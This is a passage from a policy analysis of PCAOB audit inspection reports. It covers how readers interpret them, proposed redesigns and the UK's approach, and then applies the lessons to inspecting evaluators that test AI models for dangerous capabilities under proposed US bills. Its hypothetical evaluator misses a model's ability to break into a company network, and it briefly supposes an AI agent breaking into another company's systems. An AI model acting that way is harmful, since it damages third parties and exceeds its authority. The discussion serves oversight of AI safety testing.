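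Nor does private disclosure explain why the share prices of larger companies seem not to move, because ordinary shareholders get no briefings.

### How people judge the reports in experiments

Experiments can separate the effect of reading a report from everything else that a committee or investor knows. In *The impact of anecdotal data in regulatory audit firm inspection reports*, Wainberg, Kida and colleagues (2013) gave managers and other business professionals inspection reports on two audit firms and asked them to evaluate the firms as if they were audit committee members. The researchers varied how many deficiencies the reports described and how many audits the inspectors had reviewed.

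To compare firms, readers need both the number of deficiencies and the number of audits inspected. Suppose inspectors find six deficiencies in 60 audits at one firm and four in 10 audits at another. The second firm has four times as many deficiencies per audit, but a reader who only counts deficiencies will prefer it. The participants made roughly this mistake, focusing on the number of deficiencies and giving too little weight, or none, to the number of audits. Wainberg and colleagues call this an anecdotal bias, because vivid accounts of particular failures draw attention away from the statistics.

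*An Investigation into PCAOB Reporting Deficiencies* (Wainberg, 2010), a dissertation that seems to be the origin of the later article, found that readers still focused on the anecdotes even when the report gave them informative statistics. Two simple decision aids helped participants take the statistics into account.

Lennox and Pittman found no significant reaction to the early reports among large audit firms' clients, although the largest firms had the longest lists of deficiencies. If audit committees had read the reports as the experiment's participants did, those firms should have suffered badly. Either most committees did not read the lists, or they already knew enough about the big firms to discount what the lists said. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because its participants had to read the reports and had no history with either firm.

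The mistake may also be less common now. Since July 2023 the PCAOB's website has displayed deficiency rates, so readers don't have to calculate them, and many chairs said they look at these rates. But rates can also be misread. The Center for Audit Quality understated an improvement it had every reason to advertise when it wrote in August 2026 that deficiencies at the six largest firms had declined 13 percent from the previous year. The number of deficient audits had fallen from 81 to 39, out of 312 in each year, which is a decline of 13 percentage points, or more than 50 percent.

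*An Examination of the Effects of PCAOB Inspection Selection Method* (Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments on investors. One concerned what the paper calls a "micro" investment and the other a "macro" one, presumably meaning a single company and something broader. The researchers tested three kinds of report. The first listed only deficiencies, as PCAOB reports always have. The second also listed only deficiencies, but under a system in which inspectors would report strengths as well. The third included some strengths, but more deficiencies. The researchers also varied whether inspectors had chosen the audits by risk or at random.

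Disclosing strengths affected the investors' decisions by changing their view of the audits' quality and their trust in the company's accounts. This makes sense because today's reports describe only what went wrong and leave readers to guess at the rest.

In the macro experiment, but not in the micro one, the investors considered how inspectors had selected the audits. Ignoring the selection method would hardly have misled a reader of the 2023 inspection results, because random and risk-based selections had nearly the same deficiency rate that year. A reader who ignored it in the 2024 results would have been far too pessimistic about other audits.

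Laboratory results like these show how a report can bias a reader. The direction of that bias is more likely to carry over to practice than its size, which the experiments probably overstate because the participants had little else to consider. A real audit committee has met its auditor many times, has heard the firm's side of the story and would need time and effort to make a change. Managers playing directors may also be less practised at reading these reports than a chair with ten years' experience, and 46 percent of the chairs the PCAOB interviewed in 2024 had that much.

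An experiment of this kind provides no evidence about people who never open the report. If a redesigned report improved every reader's judgement but only one investor in 50 looked at it, the average investor would be barely better informed. A clearer layout would help Nagler's members, who think audit quality is fine, only if something first gave them a reason to look at the report.

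## Disclosure designs that might inform readers better

The PCAOB could make its reports more useful by changing what they contain, when they appear or who receives them. Its staff drafted a new format in the summer of 2026, and the UK's audit regulator already does several things that the PCAOB does not. Most of the most informative changes would require an Act of Congress.

### The staff's illustrative report

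In May 2026 the PCAOB launched the Inspections Modernization Council, a panel of outsiders who advise it on changing its inspections. On 24 August the PCAOB (2026) posted papers from the council's summer meetings. The papers include an illustrative inspection report, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Shares Discussion Materials Related to Inspection Modernization Council’s Summer 2026 Meetings* (2026). PCAOB staff wrote them for discussion, and the Board has not adopted them.

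In slides for the council, PCAOB staff propose a new report format that would drop Parts I.A, I.B and I.C. The public section would open with a summary and a "firm at a glance" page, followed by any quality control criticisms already made public from earlier reports and then a chart of the audits inspected. Descriptions of individual deficiencies would move to an appendix. This would suit Diana Glassman, who wanted only the main points.

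Staff would also grade what inspectors find in each audit:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Audit failure / not independent | The firm lacked enough evidence for an opinion and should do more work, or it may not have been independent of its client |
| Improvement required | The firm significantly breached standards or rules, but the file as a whole makes a material error unlikely and the opinion needs no further work |
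| No / limited improvement required | Inspectors found nothing wrong, or nothing significant |

Some of today's Part I.A findings would receive the middle grade. For example, the grade for Ernst & Young's audit of "Issuer B" would depend on whether the rest of the file made up for the missing tests. The reports would omit insignificant findings and, apparently, independence breaches that the firm caught itself, which account for all 105 breaches in Ernst & Young's latest report.

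Grades should help readers who just count deficiencies, as the participants in Wainberg and colleagues' experiment did, because those readers would at least be counting failures. Ken Goldman and the Center for Audit Quality's council of audit committee members have asked for something like this. But the scale has no separate grade for audits where the accounts turned out to be wrong, which is what investors most want to know. The staff would add public data on each firm's restatements, which would partly make up for the missing grade.

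The main drawback of the new scale is that it would make results harder to compare with past ones. Kramer, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls the reports an "irreplaceable measuring stick", and the new scale would replace it just when readers need to know whether the fall from 26 percent to 8 percent was real. The PCAOB could reduce this problem by grading a few years of old findings on the new scale. This looks feasible because its staff keep a database of inspection report data going back to the regulator's first years.

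Grades also make leniency harder to spot, because a senior official who wanted to please a firm could downgrade a finding instead of removing it. Publishing the number of findings downgraded after the firm responded would help.

The PCAOB may not need to leave out minor findings either. Steven Grey, another member of the Investor Advisory Group, said at the PCAOB's April meeting that he was not worried about too much information in company filings, because AI can now summarise it quickly. The PCAOB already offers data from its reports as downloadable files, so it could include the minor findings there instead of in the main text.

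### An overall rating from small samples

The best evidence that an overall rating would inform readers better is that clients responded to the opinions in peer reviews. A rating is easy to read and compare, and audit committee chairs already compare firms' deficiency rates because they have nothing better.

Audit firms object that inspectors review a small sample chosen largely for risk, so ranking firms by the results would be misleading. In its August 2026 article, the Center for Audit Quality warns against using the reports to rank firms, but it also asks the PCAOB to make the results more comparable, and investors would probably use more comparable results to compare firms.

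The firms are right about the samples, at least for the Big Four. If the PCAOB gave a "satisfactory" rating to any firm with a deficiency rate below 10 percent, PricewaterhouseCoopers would have passed in the 2025 inspections with six deficient audits out of 64, and KPMG would have failed with eight. A firm whose true rate was exactly 10 percent would pass a little more than half the time.

A client might learn more from a profile of each firm's weak areas. The PCAOB (2026) found PricewaterhouseCoopers' deficiencies mainly in revenue and long-lived assets. At KPMG, the PCAOB (2026) found them mainly in inventory and other assets. A retailer with a large inventory could ask KPMG about the inventory deficiencies, although eight audits are a small sample for a profile.

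Ratings would become even less reliable under the staff's inspection plans. Inspectors would do 10 to 25 ordinary audit reviews at a large firm they considered lower risk and 25 to 60 at a higher-risk one, plus extra reviews aimed at particular risks. If they found two deficient audits out of 20, the 95 percent interval for the firm's true deficiency rate would run from about 3 to 30 percent.

These plans could also create an unintended rating of the firms. The PCAOB discloses how many audits it inspects at each firm, and the numbers for the Big Four have always been similar. If it inspected 20 audits at one firm and 55 at another, readers would conclude that it trusted the first firm more. The staff asked the council whether this was a concern. The number of inspections might be the most informative number in the report, since it would reflect everything the inspectors knew about the firm,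 including things they may not publish, and firms would probably fight it for the same reason.

### What a British audit committee receives

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which inspects the auditors of the UK's most important companies, has for years graded whole audits. Its four grades are good, limited improvements required, improvements required, and significant improvements required. The FRC sends the results of an inspection to both the audit firm and the chair of the company's audit committee. Its published reports on the largest firms give the proportions of audits in the different grades, examples of good practice, and findings on quality control, but do not attach a grade to any named company.

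A British audit committee therefore does not have to rely on its auditor for the results or work out whether it is "Issuer B". The FRC also expects the committee to tell shareholders, in the company's annual report, what an inspection of its audit found. The company thus links the finding to its own accounts and can explain what happened next.

The British public figures are no better for ranking firms. The FRC's headline figure is the share of audits that receive either of the top two grades, which makes it much like the PCAOB's deficiency rate subtracted from 100%. The FRC usually inspects only about 20 audits a year at each of the Big Four, so a single audit moves the figure by about five percentage points, and the FRC warns against reading much into year-to-year changes.

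The British example shows that a regulator can send inspection results straight to audit committees, but not that the committees make better decisions with them. A good test would use the FRC's private grades to see whether companies whose audits fell just below the cutoff change auditor, or at least the partner in charge, more often than companies just above it. Aobdia found that US companies more often left their auditor after a Part I finding on their own audit, which suggests the grades would have some effect. The effect might be larger in Britain, where big listed companies must put their audit out to tender at least every ten years. A US committee that is content with its auditor may never hold a tender in which to use what it has learned.

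British auditors may soon give investors grades too. Jen Sisson told the Investor Advisory Group that the FRC had just added a graded element to the section of the audit report on the hardest judgements. No auditor had yet reported that way, but she thought it would be a "huge step forward" if it worked.

### Naming the companies

Naming the companies whose audits were inspected would let investors connect inspection findings to specific companies, and that connection seems to make share prices respond at small companies. It would also show which audits passed. The six largest firms had 273 inspected audits outside Part I.A in 2025, and shareholders in the audited companies don't know that inspectors checked those audits and found no serious problem.

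Whether prices would respond is less clear at large companies, which analysts, credit rating agencies and short sellers already study. But investors could at least find out. Sandy Peters, who also spoke at the April meeting, argued that investors see so little of the audit that they need more transparency to hold audit committees accountable.

The strongest objection to naming companies is that they would suffer for their auditors' mistakes, even though roughly 39 out of 40 deficient audits have not led to a material restatement. If naming a $10 billion company lowered its share price by 1 percent, its shareholders would lose $100 million on paper over accounts that were probably right. The company also has no formal chance to respond, because the PCAOB sends its draft report only to the audit firm. Clients would presumably join their auditors in contesting findings, which would delay reports.

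Publishing a list of inspected companies might reveal which ones had findings, even if the list didn't say. Reports usually give the industry of a company whose audit was deficient. If the list contained only one or two companies in that industry, readers could guess which company it was.

A narrower version would name a company only when inspectors graded its audit a failure and the auditor's extra work had not yet settled whether the accounts were right. Investors in those companies have the most reason to want this information. The British approach, in which the audit committee discloses the findings, is gentler. The SEC could presumably require this in the US, since auditors are free to tell their clients about the findings, but some auditors might then tell their clients less.

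### More inspection of quality control, and more secrecy

The staff slides also describe how inspections might shift their focus from individual audits to firms' quality control systems. Inspectors would first assess the whole firm's risk, using signs such as staff turnover, private equity ownership, lawsuits and lost clients. They would then test its main quality controls, including those over training, independence and the use of AI.

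The staff would grade a quality control problem by how much harm it could do and how likely it was to affect other audits or other parts of the system:

| Grade | Harm and likelihood |
|---|---|
| Severe | Both high |
| High | One high, the other moderate |
| Moderate | Both moderate, or one high and the other low |
| Low | Both low, or one low and the other moderate |

In the staff's example, anything graded moderate or above would count as a deficiency.

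The public would not see most of these grades, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps quality control criticisms secret while the firm has a chance to fix them. If inspectors spend more time on quality control and review fewer audits, more of what they learn will be kept secret. The staff would publish significant breaches of auditing standards found during quality control work, which would offset some of the loss. Still, the public reports could become less informative, even though the change is meant to help the PCAOB learn more from inspections.

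One PCAOB Board member has doubts about the shift for a different reason. In the 2026 speech *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, the member supports more attention to quality control but would hesitate to abandon the present reviews without first asking whether they have done the most to improve audits.

Publishing quality control findings immediately would solve the secrecy problem but weaken firms' incentive to fix faults quickly. This drawback may be smaller than firms fear. Audit committee chairs told the PCAOB that they see open discussion of these findings as a sign of a firm's commitment to improve, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB releases summary of audit committee chair conversations following transitional year*. But firms choose what to say in those discussions, and clients might be less forgiving if they read the findings in the regulator's own words.

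The staff suggest milder steps. The PCAOB could describe common faults across firms in thematic reports, and could say more about a criticism once a firm has failed to fix it. Thematic reports would help an audit committee decide what to ask but would not identify the firm that had the problem.

### Publishing before shareholders vote

Prompt publication matters most to shareholders who vote on the auditor, because most large US companies hold their annual meetings between April and June. Jeffrey Mahoney wants investors to use inspection reports in those votes, so they would need the reports by early spring. The PCAOB published reports on the largest firms' 2024 inspections in time, but the next set came out in August 2026, after nearly all the meetings.

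The staff aims to publish the report by 30 June, ten months after fieldwork ends, which is still too late for most of the votes. In theory, the report could come out at the end of January if the staff wrote a draft in the two months after August, gave the firm its 30 days, left the Board a month to decide and waited 30 days for a possible SEC review.

There is decent evidence that publishing reports faster would help, since Acito and colleagues found that share prices responded more to fresher findings. But faster publication would leave less time to get disputed findings right. In TXCPA's *PSC Supports PCAOB Draft Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026), a committee of Texas accountants asks the PCAOB to balance timely reporting with due process and accuracy. The PCAOB could publish undisputed findings first and add the others later. It already does something similar during an SEC review,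 when it withholds only the disputed passages.

The staff are also considering separate dates for the public and non-public parts of a report. The public part could then come out sooner, because it would not have to wait for the quality control findings. But the firm has 12 months to fix those findings, starting from the date of the report that contains them. If the non-public part came out six months later than now, any findings the firm failed to fix would also become public six months later.

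### Yearly delivery to audit committees

Goldman proposed that auditors give their inspection reports to audit committees every year, and the PCAOB's chairman, Logothetis, welcomed the idea in April 2026. It would cost the least of these ideas and would reach committees that never visit the PCAOB's website. Logothetis also wants to spend half his time out of the office, mostly meeting audit committees. Goldman put the number of US public companies at about 4,000, so Logothetis would struggle to meet every committee, but auditors could email their reports to all of them.

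Delivering inspection reports to audit committees would probably bring only a modest gain, since most of the committee chairs PCAOB staff interviewed said they already looked at the report or the website, and the rest could have downloaded it for free. Delivery would help more at small companies, whose committees the PCAOB rarely interviews. But some small companies have no working audit committee to receive the report, and small audit firms are inspected only about every three years, so their clients could receive the same report three times.

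A better rule would require the auditor to state on an attached page whether inspectors had reviewed the company's audit, what they found and what the auditor did about it. Many auditors already provide this information, and the rule would require the others to do so. It might face legal objections, because the PCAOB would be using auditors to deliver information that it is not allowed to give companies itself.

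Neither version informs shareholders directly. Sisson reminded Logothetis in April that investors should be the PCAOB's main audience, because audit committees act on their behalf.

### Which changes need Congress

| Change | Who could make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grading audit findings by severity | PCAOB | It largely controls the form of its public reports |
| An overall rating | PCAOB, if it rests on audit findings alone | A rating that drew on quality control criticisms could reveal what the Act protects |
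| Publishing quality control criticisms at once | Congress | The Act gives firms 12 months to fix them |
| Sending companies the findings on their own audits | Congress | The Act bars the PCAOB from sharing them |
| Naming companies in the public reports | Probably Congress | The Act makes information from inspections confidential |
| Faster release | PCAOB, for most of the delay | The Act sets only the 30 days for requesting an SEC review |
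| Yearly delivery of public reports | PCAOB, with SEC approval | Auditors would need a new rule, and the SEC approves PCAOB rules |

The PCAOB has not yet decided on any of these changes. Logothetis (2026) said in July, in *Chairman Logothetis Statement on the PCAOB’s Draft Strategic Goals and Objectives*, that nearly 70 comment letters had shown a clear desire for more transparency in how the PCAOB evaluates and communicates inspection results. In November the Board approved its plan for 2026 to 2030, which commits it to more contact with investors and audit committees to make inspection findings more transparent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The plan does not settle the format of the reports. The PCAOB speech *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass* recounts that the PCAOB took 15 years to revise the first Board's choices about what to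 disclose, even though it could have changed many of them without asking Congress.

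## Whether inspection reports on AI evaluators would inform those who rely on them

Lawmakers now face similar disclosure questions about AI evaluators, the organisations that test AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour and report the results. A customer or investor who reads that a model passed its tests cannot tell whether the tests were any good, just as a shareholder cannot tell a careful audit from a careless one. Published inspections of evaluators might help, but any prediction about who would use them is an inference from the evidence on auditors.

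### Who tests AI models and who pays

Developers test their own models. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test some of them, as does the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current approach as, in effect, requiring approval before a developer can release an advanced model.

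According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will each hire an external safety auditor by 31 December 2026. Each also aims to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance by the end of January. The promises are voluntary, set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and don't provide for anyone to check the auditors' work. Jay Clayton, who chairs the government task force behind the promises, will be familiar with the idea of checking auditors because he was chairman of the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, from 2017 to 2020.

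Under this arrangement the developer presumably pays its auditor, as a public company does. Taxpayers fund CAISI, and METR has relied on donations rather than developers' fees.

The results matter to people making different decisions. A developer decides whether to release a model, and a government decides whether to allow the release. A business customer decides whether to trust the model with its data and systems, and an insurer decides what to charge for covering the risk. Shareholders have had more at stake since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia were already listed, but they have large businesses that depend much less on the safety of any one model.

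### What the public would learn under each proposal

The idea of an overseer for AI auditors predates the current bills. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposed an audit oversight board. Such a board could publish anything from a list of approved auditors to full inspection reports. Even a list might have some effect, since audit firms outside the US gained clients when it became public that the PCAOB inspected them.

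*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading AI companies. Several of its authors work for organisations with an interest in the outcome, including METR, Apollo Research, the product-testing company UL Solutions and the insurance start-up AI Underwriting Company. Evaluators, like accountants, may be keener on more auditing than on published criticism of auditors, though these affiliations aren't a reason to dismiss the proposal.

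The most detailed federal proposal is Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under its July text, a developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, the evaluator would submit its planned tests and methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. Commerce would have to revoke the licence if the evaluator seriously departed from its plan or its methods became obsolete. Commerce would also have to revoke it if a model the evaluator had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless the evaluator had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

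The evaluator would report to the developer and to Commerce at least every six months. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Each report would describe the evaluator's methods and any limits on its access, and a senior person at the evaluator would certify that the evaluator had no conflicts of interest. Readers would therefore learn a good deal about how the evaluator worked, but only from its own account, as redacted by the developer.

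The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), also from Trahan's office, lists no public inspection report on individual evaluators. The closest item is a yearly report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office on the market for evaluators and their independence from the industry. The office need not assess whether any particular evaluator's tests were sound.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would give an inspector even less to work with. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence, could certify themselves, and would never have to meet standards set by the Commerce Department. They would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny,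 2026). Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

Of two newer bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model and, like Trahan's bill, would rely on private evaluators. The other, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside the AI companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises more transparency from developers but does not mention reports on the evaluators. Government evaluators would not depend on a developer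 for their fees, but they could still design a bad test, and someone outside the agency would have to check for that.

States could fill some of these gaps, for example by requiring published inspections of evaluators even if Congress did not. The July version of Trahan's bill would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on auditing and independent verification of frontier AI, but Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version and the two newer bills all leave stronger state laws in place.

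### Findings that readers could trace

Inspection findings about auditors seem to move share prices only when readers can tell which company they concern. Identifying the company would be much easier with AI evaluators. If an audit firm has 1,000 clients and its report lists three deficient audits, any given client has a 0.3 percent chance of being one of them. If an AI evaluator has three clients and its report lists one deficient evaluation, the chance is 33 percent. One more detail, such as a mention of biology tests that only one of the three models went through, would identify the client.

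This probably makes a reaction more likely, but it also makes the PCAOB's practice of withholding names nearly useless. A regulator inspecting AI evaluators would have to either name the model or leave out almost everything, because almost every detail would identify it. Developers would have a strong reason to push for the omissions.

The price evidence also comes from very small companies that few analysts follow, whereas AI developers are some of the most closely watched companies in the world. Once a model is public, researchers, customers and criminals test it, and one of them may well find a missed capability before an inspector does. An inspection report would add the most information about models that outsiders cannot test, such as those a developer uses only internally. Trahan's bill would also cover the risks from these internal models.

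It might take years to find out whether shareholders used the reports, because a small reaction in share prices could be real without being statistically significant. Suppose four listed developers each had one report a year on their evaluator, and their shares were as volatile as those of the companies with large auditors in Abbott and colleagues' study of share offerings. The average reaction over three days would have to be about 5 percent to be statistically significant after one year, and a little over 2 percent after five.

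### Checking a test against a standard

The PCAOB inspects auditors against its auditing standards, but inspectors of AI evaluators would have much less to measure against. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a blueprint for a federal framework requires outside audits that rely on methods and deliverables that do not exist yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

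Trahan's bill partly solves this problem by having each evaluator submit its own plan, which an inspector could use as the standard. But plans could differ widely, and an evaluator that promised little and delivered it would look better than one that promised a lot and fell slightly short, so their results would not be comparable. Small numbers would make comparison harder still. An evaluator with two clients might produce only four reports a year. If inspectors found one of the four deficient, the 95 percent interval for its underlying deficiency rate would run from about 5 to 70 percent.

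PCAOB inspectors often cannot tell whether a company's accounts are wrong, but an inspector of AI evaluators who had access to the model could run the test again. Trahan's bill lets Commerce order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. A larger share of the inspectors' findings could then be about wrong results, which most readers care about, and not only about thin evidence. The developer would need to still have the version of the model that was tested. The bill requires the developer and the evaluator to keep the report and its supporting materials for five years, but does not specifically mention the model.

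Security would limit what an inspector could publish about such a failure. The bill lets developers redact evaluation reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, their methods of preventing risk, public safety or national security, and an inspection report would probably need similar exceptions. The bill's exceptions are broad, although Commerce can review a redaction that looks excessive. But the useful part of a finding is often harmless. For example, an inspector could report that the evaluator gave the model one hour when its plan required ten, which would help customers judge the evaluator and be of almost no use to an attacker.

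### Reports that outlast the model

A developer that released a model every six weeks would release about seven more in the ten months that PCAOB staff would allow between fieldwork and publication. A report on that schedule would usually come too late for anyone deciding whether to use or approve the tested model.

A finding about the evaluator's method would stay useful for longer than a finding about the model. If the evaluator gives every model too little time to complete a task, its later reports will have the same flaw, and a reader who learns of it after ten months can discount all of them. The inspection report would need to describe the flaw, because readers could not tell from a count of deficient evaluations whether it was still there.

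### Who could act, and who would want to

A developer might struggle to replace an evaluator that inspectors had criticised, as the largest companies struggle to replace their auditors. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and a new evaluator would need staff, secure access to the model and time to learn how it works. If three evaluators could do the work and inspectors criticised one, the other two might not have room for its clients.

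The developer may not want a stricter evaluator. Trahan's bill and the promises to the White House both let the developer choose who tests its models. An audit committee has at least some duty to shareholders when it picks an auditor, but a developer in a hurry to release a model could use inspection reports to find the evaluator that misses the most. This worry is plausible because BF Borgers grew despite terrible inspection results. The independent board committees that the six developers have promised could help if they chose the evaluator, but so far their job is only to review compliance.

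Customers and shareholders of AI companies may also care less about inspection reports on evaluators than audit clients and investors care about PCAOB reports. An investor who relies on a bad audit risks their own money. If an evaluator misses that a model can help build a weapon or attack a power grid, most of the harm falls on people who never bought the model or the shares. Customers would care more about failures that affect them directly, such as an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems while working for them.

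The law can change how much shareholders care. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a missed capability could cost the company money. By contrast, Trahan's bill would make licensed evaluators immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Plaintiffs' lawyers seem to read PCAOB reports on small auditors closely, but this immunity would leave them little use for inspection reports on evaluators.

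Of the possible readers, governments would have the clearest motive and the most power to act on inspection reports. But they would not need published reports, because the inspector could share its findings with them privately, as the PCAOB does with the SEC.

### An evaluator that missed a capability

Suppose a law like the July version of Trahan's bill is in force and a separate board inspects evaluators much as the PCAOB inspects auditors. The board is hypothetical, but the deadlines for evaluators and developers come from the bill.

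On 1 March, an evaluator reports that a new model cannot break into a well-defended company network on its own. The developer releases the model and publishes a redacted copy of the report by the end of the month. On 1 June, the board's inspectors notice that the evaluator gave the model one hour per attempt instead of the ten its plan required. When they rerun the test with ten hours per attempt, the model breaks in.

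| Who learns | When | What they could still do | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | 1 June | Retest the model, or dispute the finding | Inference: inspectors raise it at once |
| The developer and the Commerce Department | 8 June to 8 July | Restrict the model, add safeguards or order a new assessment | Bill: seven days after the evaluator accepts that its result was wrong. Inference: it takes up to 30 days to accept |
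| Customers, insurers and shareholders | By 1 October | Add controls, switch models, raise premiums or sell shares | Bill: next report due after six months, published within 30 days. Inference: the finding survives redaction |
| Readers of the inspection report | 30 April of the next year | Discount the evaluator's other results | Inference: fieldwork ends on 30 June and the report takes ten months |

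The seven-day deadline is weaker than it looks because it starts when the evaluator decides that its earlier result no longer holds, not when inspectors find the mistake. An evaluator that argued for two months would delay the correction by two months. The 72-hour deadline for alerting Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk also starts only when the evaluator decides that the model poses one. The inspectors would do better to tell Commerce themselves on 1 June. If Commerce found the danger imminent, it could then suspend use of the model while the evaluator and the board argued.

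The gap between July and October results from the bill, which requires developers to publish the regular reports but not the corrections in between. The correction would go to state attorneys general who had asked for copies, but not to a hospital running the model. A large customer could negotiate a contract requiring the developer to pass on any correction within a day or two, much as some audit committees get inspection results from their auditors long before publication. Small customers would rarely have the bargaining power to get such a term.

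Readers' options by October also depend on how the developer released the model. If it runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can restrict it for everyone in an afternoon. If it was released for download, people already have copies, and a correction can only serve as a warning to possible victims to improve their defences.

By the following April, newer models would probably have replaced the March model, so customers would have little use for what the inspection report said about it. The report might be most useful to other evaluators. Any that also allow one hour per attempt may have missed the same capability in models still in use, and unless someone warned them earlier, they would have kept making the mistake for the ten months after the inspection ended. The board could prevent this by publishing a short notice about the flaw in June, without naming the model or the evaluator,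 and leaving the rest for the full report.
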